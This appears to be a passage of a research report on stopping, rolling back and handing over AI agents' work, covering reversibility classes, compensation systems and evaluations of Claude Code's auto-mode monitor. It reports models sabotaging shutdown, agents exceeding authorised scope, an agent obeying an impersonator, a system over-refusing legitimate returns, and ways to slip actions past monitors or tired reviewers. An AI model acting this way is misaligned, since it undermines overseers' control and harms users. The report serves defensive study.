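### What a stopped agent leaves running

Stopping a software agent isn't a single action either. Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene, each with different gaps:

| Where to intervene | What can go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued may still run | Model provider |
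| Access to tools | The host may retry or use another tool | The company using the agent |
| The host's server | The host can start again elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | The host keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Export controls limit who can buy them, not what they run | Chip maker or regulator |
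| The power supply | Logs may be lost | Utility or data centre |

None of these undoes a message the agent has already sent, or a payment or database change it has already made. Perez adds that the list isn't complete. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they had been communicating through a shared software repository, and closing that channel would have been another way to intervene.

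An agent may also have delegated parts of its task to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (*Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025) point out that a host can reliably interrupt such work only if it tracks every process the agent has started or delegated. They also call for procedures for resuming safely after a false alarm. Without these, stopping the database migration for a false alarm could leave the company's billing system just as broken as stopping it for a real one.

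Tomašev and colleagues also propose milder responses than a full stop, such as limiting how often a particular agent can make requests. Their proposal is for future markets in which many agents trade with one another, and they haven't tested it. But slowing an agent down could be useful wherever a sudden halt is dangerous. The host could let the agent finish the current batch of records while a person looks at the alarm.

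The stop also has to work without the model's cooperation. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Telling a model to allow the shutdown didn't reliably prevent this, and most models resisted more when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. But the host is ordinary software, so its operator can cancel a password or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes.

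These experiments used artificial situations, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among 1,213 real incidents. One was a Cruise taxi that drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. Cruise said at the time that the car was moving to a safer place to stop, so this may have been a minimal risk manoeuvre rather than resistance.

Agents can also be too willing to stop. In another case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. The host therefore has to check who is giving the command, and the agent should have no part in deciding whether to accept it.

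### What the EU AI Act means by a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording implies that a system can also halt in an unsafe state. High-risk systems include some that make decisions about jobs or credit.

However, Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. For an agent, reaching a safe state depends on which parts someone stops, in what order, and what they preserve at each step, none of which the Act covers. The provider has to build in a way to stop the system, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) has to assign people to oversee it, but no public authority has the power to press the stop button.

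There is a good reason not to put a single definition of a safe state in the Act, since safe states differ between systems. Software that screens job applicants might reach one by making no more decisions, while a system that controls a power grid has to keep the electricity on. Detailed definitions could come from technical standards for each industry, as they do for chemical plants. But someone has to write those standards, and an agent's tasks may vary too much for one standard to cover.

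For the agent that pays suppliers, a useful definition of a safe stop would probably require that every payment has a matching order, no scheduled call is pending, and the records are intact. A host could check most of this before reporting that the agent had stopped safely. For a general-purpose agent, someone would first have to know which of its actions belong together, which is the same difficulty as writing an envelope for general computer use.

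Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None specifies the order of steps for stopping. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also studied about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first labelled the reports separately. Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed before the final analysis and decided the hard cases personally. Removing incidents in which AI played only a minor part left 1,213.

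Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the cases, or about 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies, courts, government agencies and infrastructure providers. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For autonomous systems, technology was missing more often than legal authority, in 30 cases compared with 5.

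The coding is not very reliable. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also reviewed 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so the models sometimes made the same mistake. The definition of a stop also seems hard to apply consistently. A shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child counted as no stop, because the harm was already complete. But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counted as a stop.

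The catalogue also leaves out many successes, because people rarely report a harm that someone quietly prevented. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how often stopping works in general.

The study provides very little evidence about language-model agents. The autonomous systems it covers include self-driving cars and robots, and only 6 of the 30 cases of missing technology involved software agents. It mainly examined what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible, rather than what condition the stop left things in.

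That condition matters most when people depend on the agent's work. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, a misaligned agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when someone stops their AI systems, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep the water running.

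## Can the fallback undo what the agent has done?

Much of what an agent does on a computer can be undone. If an agent overwrites a file and the host has kept the old version, a monitor that detects the mistake an hour later can still restore the file. A car's fallback, by contrast, has to take over before a crash because a crash can't be reversed.

Reversibility can therefore serve the same purpose for an agent as the recoverable set does for a machine. Suppose the fallback is to undo every action since the last state known to be good. The agent stays in a recoverable state until it takes an action that the host can't undo. Only that action requires an alarm before it runs. Waiting for clearer evidence normally lowers the fallback's chance of success, but hardly does so when the actions are reversible, so the monitor can wait.

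Undoing is still a weaker protection than Simplex, which keeps a machine from ever entering the failure set. A system that relies on undoing enters the set and then leaves it, which is acceptable only if the failure does no lasting harm in the meantime. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website in seconds, but some customers may already have paid it.

### Restore, rollback and compensation

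The simplest way to undo something is to restore a saved copy, called a checkpoint. *L3M* (2026) describes host software that stores a file's old contents before a tool writes to it. At the end of each turn, the host groups the stored copies into a single entry in an undo history. A checkpoint can also hold the agent's context or a whole virtual computer.

Databases can keep changes provisional by grouping them into a transaction. The changes take effect together when the program commits the transaction. Before the commit, the database can roll them back, normally without other users seeing them, but afterward it cannot. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a database tool that commits each update before returning a result to the agent, so a later rollback command could not undo the update.

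Transactions work badly for tasks that take a long time or involve many users, because they slow everyone else down. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. It splits a long transaction into short ones, each of which commits as soon as it finishes, and pairs each with a compensation, a new action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps. For example, cancelling a flight compensates for booking it. Unlike a rollback, a compensation leaves traces, such as a fee or an entry on a bank statement, and other people can see and act on the original step before the compensation runs.

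### A flight, an email and a deleted draft

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for 12 May. The agent books one for 12 June, emails the itinerary to a client and deletes the draft itinerary from the user's private folder. The monitor detects the wrong date only after the deletion.

The host can restore the draft if it saved a copy first. It can't restore the airline's records, but it can cancel the booking, perhaps for a $60 fee. It can't take back the email. A second message can correct the date, but the client will still know what the first one said. That hardly matters here, but if the itinerary had included the user's passport number, a correction would not help.

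Sagas usually compensate in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that created a folder and put a file in it has to remove the file before the folder. But in the Lisbon example, the correction should go out last, because nobody knows what to write in it until the airline confirms the cancellation. The order of the original steps matters even more. If the host had held the first email until the booking had been checked, the alarm would have cost the user $60 at most.

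Waghmare and Sufi sort actions like these into five reversibility classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Searching for flights | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Deleting a draft that the host has copied | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Booking a refundable flight | Ask, or use an approved budget |
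| R3 | Hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing a client | Never act alone |

A call takes the class of its least reversible effect, and a call to an unrecognised tool counts as R4. An action qualifies as R1 only if the host has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

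Even reading can be irreversible, because an agent that has read private data can leak it by fetching a web page whose address contains the data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore designed their software to treat such a fetch as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29 runs, while a rule that paused only before changes would have done so in 18. Both rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. Of 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause.

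### How much of an agent's work is reversible?

The answer depends on whether we count actions or tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls without information about how they fitted together into tasks. The sample also gives more weight to long jobs with many small steps, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

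Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect most long tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 200 calls would have an 80% chance of making at least one irreversible call. In practice, such calls probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true figure would be lower.

Waghmare and Sufi instead counted tools, and their draft labels put 62% of 536 agent tools in R0, 6% in R1, 3% in R2, 7% in R3 and 21% in R4. By these labels, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible. But the labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft labels. Most of the others were stricter. The review sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, but Sufi rated only two tools in the whole sample as restorable.

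### Compensating automatically

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply sagas to agents that choose their steps as they go. A developer can't write the recovery procedure for such an agent in advance, because nobody knows which steps it will take. RAC works from a record of what actually happened:

1. The host logs every tool call, with its inputs and result.
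2. If a call fails for a temporary reason, the host tries it again after a pause.
3. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, the host works backwards through the log and compensates for every completed call.
5. The host adds an account of all this to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

For step 4, the host needs a record of which tool reverses which and where to find the inputs. Canceling a flight, for instance, requires the confirmation number from the booking. The agent's developer or the tool's maker can supply these pairs. If neither does, a language model has to infer them. RAC responds to errors, but a monitor's alarm could start the same procedure.

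In simulated customer service, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks and 90% of retail tasks. With RAC, the figures were 97% and 100%, including cases where the agent correctly handed the customer to a person and left nothing half-done. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its compensations in advance, did about as well.

In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two runs out of three, SagaLLM in one and ordinary agents in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that RAC doesn't guarantee a clean recovery, at least when a language model chooses the compensations.

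A system can also carry out far more compensations than it needs to. In another test, machines in a factory schedule broke down permanently, and the right response was to give up cleanly. Without limits on its planning, SagaLLM made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped.

A more worrying weakness of RAC is that it assumes a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. This is sensible for a tool that prints text on a screen, and Perera and colleagues point out that raising an error there would interrupt harmless work. But RAC would treat an email tool the same way, because it has no "unsend". In the Lisbon example, RAC could cancel the flight, restore the draft and finish the rollback while the client still had the wrong date. Reversibility classes would help the host distinguish tools that have no effects to undo from tools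 whose effects can't be undone.

STRATUS, a group of agents that repair failures in cloud computing systems, undoes failed repairs so that its agents can experiment more safely. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how it treats each attempted repair as a transaction. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and whether they are kept or reversed depends on a measure of the failure's severity. If an agent restarts a service and the failure gets worse, for example, the undo agent reverses the steps and another attempt can begin. The aim is for no attempt to leave the system worse off. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired failures at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. This approach protects only what the severity measure covers. If a failed attempt also lost some customers' orders, restoring the old settings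 wouldn't recover them.

### Finding the way back before acting

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a recovery path before the agent acts. For each kind of task, a person lists which tools reverse which, and how completely. When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR works backwards from the last one and tries to assemble a sequence that would undo them all.

Each step in the recovery sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation scores lower the more it leaves unrecovered, and an irreversible step scores 0. If the person who wrote the list were 95% confident that cancelling reverses a booking, and set the loss from the fee at 10%, cancelling would score 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. The sequence takes the lowest score of any of its steps, and POLAR refuses any plan whose sequence scores below 0.80. It would allow the Lisbon booking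 alone but refuse a plan that also included the email.

Kang and colleagues tested six models in three kinds of customer service, and POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. On airline tasks, it raised the four weaker models' scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR. It often refused to return or exchange goods because those actions affect the outside world, although a customer may have a right to ask for them. Irreversibility is a reason to check an action, but refusing every irreversible action would block many useful ones.

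It isn't clear that the recovery sequences caused the gains. One variant accepted only exact inverses, and because the airline list contained none, it refused almost every change. It still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a separate run. Refusing so many changes may have protected weak models from their own mistakes. POLAR never runs its recovery sequences, so it hasn't tested whether they would work.

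The tests give another rough measure of reversibility. Among 996 decisions where POLAR had at least one candidate to score, a candidate scored at least 0.80 in 37% of airline decisions, 99% of telecom decisions and all retail decisions. These shares are probably too high because they exclude decisions with no candidates.

### Trying a command before keeping it

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but each project's settings determine what it deletes, which could include the source code. Caper, the system presented in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), therefore runs the command first and has its effects judged afterwards. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, cuts off the network and runs the command. It then gives a second language model a short report of what changed, which protected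 files the command read and what the command tried to send. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and explains the refusal to the agent.

This is similar to Sha's sorting program, where a trusted check examines the result before anyone uses it. But here a language model judges the result, so there is no proof that the judgement is right.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 72% of the dangerous tasks with no approval system, in 63% with Claude Code's auto mode and in 8% with Caper. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless versions. Without the report of effects, the same second model blocked 62% of them because it could not tell the two versions apart.

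On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, Caper reduced harm from 20% to 7%. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57% to 49%, partly because agents declined more of them. The extra delay was small. The second model typically took about three seconds to decide, with or without the report, and the snapshot added half a second to each approved command.

An earlier system, YoloFS, also shows which files have changed, but it shows them to the agent that ran the command and leaves that agent to undo the damage. In the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent reversed something in 66 runs, and harm remained in 33 of the other 36. On the broader tasks, YoloFS allowed slightly more harm than having no approval at all, because some commands had sent out passwords or keys that nobody could take back. It is better for something other than the agent to judge the effects before they become permanent.

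Caper can undo only what stays inside the workspace. It could try out deleting the Lisbon draft, but not making the booking or sending the email, because the airline and the client are outside the workspace. A malicious program could also act harmlessly when it detects the snapshot, or delay the damage until a later command. Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks like these.

### When undoing causes damage

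A compensation can fail like any other action. The airline's website may be down, or the deadline for a refund may have passed. When a compensation fails, RAC's published algorithm stops the rollback and reports an error to the user, without undoing the remaining steps. The user could be left with a cancelled hotel and a flight that is still booked.

A successful restore can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a later edit on a colleague's behalf. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's change if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a database test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original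 state but lost the row. Comparing the restored state with the original is therefore a poor test of recovery once other people have made changes.

Standard undo commands can fail in similar ways. Git, which tracks versions of code, has a command that undoes the latest commit (a saved set of changes). When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. The same action can also be reversible in one program but not in another. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. A host that relies on an undo has to test it in the setting where the agent will work and check for later changes before using it.

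### Repeated mistakes and repeated payments

A restored agent may make the same mistake again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the causes of 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have had the same fault. Nearly all the runs were in isolated test environments, so they provide little evidence about external effects.

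One remedy is to restore the surroundings but let the agent keep what it learned. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews the run, finds the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, and writes down lessons for the next attempt. The notes have to separate facts that still hold after the restore from facts that don't. For example, if the agent found a key in a drawer and took it, the key is in the drawer again after the restore, and the agent no longer has it. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks.

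Forgetting does more harm when the agent has acted on the outside world. Suppose an agent pays a $1,200 bill at 10:00, and an alarm at 10:05 makes the host restore a checkpoint from 9:55. The agent's context now shows an unpaid bill, so the agent pays it again.

A lost confirmation can cause the same mistake without any restore. For example, a payment goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent tries the payment again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 office workflows with two small Llama models. The agents completed 84% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Agents that just tried again repeated an action in 53% of trials. Newer commercial models were also much less reliable at recovering than at working under normal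 conditions.

The usual remedy for repeated actions is an idempotency key, a label that the host attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service ignores it or returns the first result. The keys worked perfectly in the three workflows where the service checked them. Most services didn't check them, so the overall rate of repeated actions fell only from 53% to 45%, and all of the improvement came from two payment workflows. An agent-side log reduced the rate only to 52%, because it recorded what the agent had requested but not whether the request had taken effect.

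Keys are also less reliable with agents than with ordinary software. An ordinary program repeats a request exactly, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model rewrites it each time. If the host calculates the key from the full text, "Invoice 81" and "Invoice no. 81" produce different keys, and the supplier gets paid twice. A key based only on the supplier and the invoice number would avoid this.

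The host can also check with the bank whether the payment exists and retry only if it doesn't. After a restore, the host also needs a record of external actions that the restore hasn't erased. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that keeps such a record and uses it to limit what a restored agent may repeat. The record must survive crashes too. In an experiment in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), agent software that kept its work and its recovery record in a single process lost every session in which that process failed.

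None of these remedies helps if the fault occurs partway through an operation with several parts. Retries, keys and the local log all failed when Sah and colleagues tested this case. Some services also don't accept keys or let the host look up earlier requests. The host then can't determine whether the payment went through, and should leave the payment alone until someone has checked with the supplier.

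## Can a person or a weaker model take over?

When a host can neither stop an agent safely nor undo what it did, it usually defers to a person. A host can also pass the work to a less capable model. Anthropic has deployed and documented both arrangements. Claude Code's auto mode hands over to the user as a last resort, and Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to an older model.

### How auto mode works

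Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. People who see many requests stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue, and some users turned the requests off. Anthropic's own agents had deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, and had tried to alter a production database.

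In auto mode, a monitor answers the requests instead:

1. The host allows low-risk actions without review. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
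3. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about it before making a final decision.
4. If the answer is still no, the host returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block.
5. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the host stops the agent and hands over to the user. If the run has no user, the host ends it.

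The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use explanations to get an action approved.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. Usually, the agent tries something else after a command is blocked. A Simplex monitor would not return control to the unverified part straight after an alarm, but here the blocked command never runs, so a false alarm only means the agent has to make another attempt.

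### How often the monitor is wrong

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went further than the user had authorised.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

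The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for an agent that makes hundreds of calls, since false alarms would often interrupt it. The 17% is a rough estimate from only 52 actions, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), but that request didn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

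Returning refusals to the agent also gives it several chances to get a dangerous action past the monitor. If each new variant of the action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would succeed before its third refusal about 43% of the time. Real variants aren't independent, and agents often find a safer way. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that this search for another route can feel like overreach when the user objected to the aim, not just to one permission.

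The monitor does much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks where the goal was clear but the request didn't say exactly what the agent could change. The system missed most of the actions that went too far. Over a third of all changes were edits inside the project folder, which the monitor never reviews. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

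*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks. All three monitors approved more than half of the out-of-bounds actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. The request didn't say to delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

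Using a stronger model in the monitor didn't reliably help, but adding a sentence that stated the limits did. With that sentence, the monitors missed fewer out-of-bounds actions (between 8% and 26%) and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence included, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would probably write less complete ones. Still, much of the monitors' apparent weakness came from not having been given the limits, which only the user could have supplied.

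### The study with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for most subscribers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. To justify the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the monitor with people.

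An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode. From the published totals, we can work out how often the two agreed:

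| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the monitor caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

Requiring both the monitor and the tester to approve every command would only have reduced the number that got through from 116 to 110. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because some commands were harder for both to recognise.

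The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had much less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a scare. The published results also omit how often the testers refused harmless commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes choosing manual approval when working on live infrastructure. Manual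 sessions could therefore have a higher rate of such harm even if people reviewed actions as well as the monitor did.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), which has the same title as the announcement, he also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through and asks for more independent evidence. He worries, for example, that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that secretly steals data.

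The tests of Caper described earlier included similar hidden harm, and auto mode missed most of it. On the broader set of 682 coding tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 15% of runs with auto mode and 20% with no approval system. They used other companies' models as both agent and monitor, so the result is better evidence about the procedure than about Anthropic's current product.

### When the fallback is worse than the monitor

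Simplex depends on the fallback being the most reliable part of the system. In Claude Code's auto mode, the last fallback is the user, who goes back to approving actions manually. This requires recognising dangerous commands, which the testers did far less reliably than the monitor.

Under the earlier condition, switching is worthwhile when prH > F, where r is the chance that the fallback prevents the harm and F is the loss from using the fallback. When the fallback is to ask a person, the expected harm, pH, has to be more than seven times F if the person catches 14% of dangerous actions, and more than twenty times F if the person catches 5%.

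These figures may understate how well people would do in a real handover. The testers acted as monitors, looking for one bad request among many harmless ones. A user who hears from the host after three refusals has good reason to look closely, but the study didn't test that situation.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closer. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant.

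The monitor therefore missed nothing, but the participants still approved 46% of the overreach. Another group, which had to decide on all 18 actions, approved 40%. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because an action can go beyond a request and still be welcome. In the group that decided on everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

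Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The groups saw at most 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A person can be a useful fallback when attentive, but is much less likely to be attentive after approving fifty routine commands.

### How many requests should a person get?

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions proposed by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, so the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

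A monitor that refers too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself, but referring too many exhausts the reviewer. With this reviewer, the best policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for a policy that referred every action. Both miss rates are high because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and the monitor was weak.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions if the monitor referred 88% of routine actions, but no chance until about 100 harmless actions if it referred 26%.

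No real reviewers took part, and the conclusion that more review can be worse follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The tester study supports that assumption, since detection fell from 17% to 5%, but it also suggests that Turan's reviewer starts out far too reliable. If people miss most dangerous commands even when fresh, asking them less often would help only a little. What the host asked them would also matter.

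### Asking people a better question

According to Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. People may therefore be more useful earlier in a task. A plan comes up once, describes the work in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user already knows.

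The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they find the dangers in them. A user may reject a safe plan because it is too elaborate, or approve one that later leads to a dangerous command.

A survey of developers also suggests that people's attention depends on what they are asked to approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They were less careful with commands than with code, where reviewing is an established habit.

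A command's text may not reveal its effects to a person either, which is the problem Caper was built to solve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and uninformative requests contributed to the damage in 31 of them. A request that listed the files the command would delete, and whether the host could restore them, would give the user a basis for deciding.

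Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then blocked only 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. The rules did reduce requests from 18 to about 11 per person.

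A user who states the limits of a task in a sentence gives the monitor information that it can't get elsewhere. The monitor can then check every action against those limits without tiring. The user who wanted old experiment files deleted knew whose files they meant and only needed to say so.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several other alternatives to a yes-or-no request, such as letting people review plans, modify a proposed action or redirect an agent during a task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return control to a person who changes the details of an action before it runs. The same document reports that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They seem to have moved from answering requests to deciding for themselves when to step in.

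Some companies reserve manual approval for the actions that are hardest to reverse. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, one manager set auto mode to never approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reviewing three important changes a day is very different from reviewing three hundred commands, so this advice conflicts less with the tester study than it seems to. The monitor can also check those three changes.

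Handing over to a person works only if someone is available. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and finished three code changes. If the host had handed over to the engineer at 1 a.m., the task would have waited until morning. A handover during overnight work is therefore a pause, with the same risks as any other stop.

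### Falling back to a weaker model

A weaker model can take over at any hour. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flag requests about dangerous uses of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An older, less capable model answers the flagged requests. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

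Anthropic later extended the arrangement to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe these routes:

| Model in use | Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Fable 5 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
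| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The system blocks the request |

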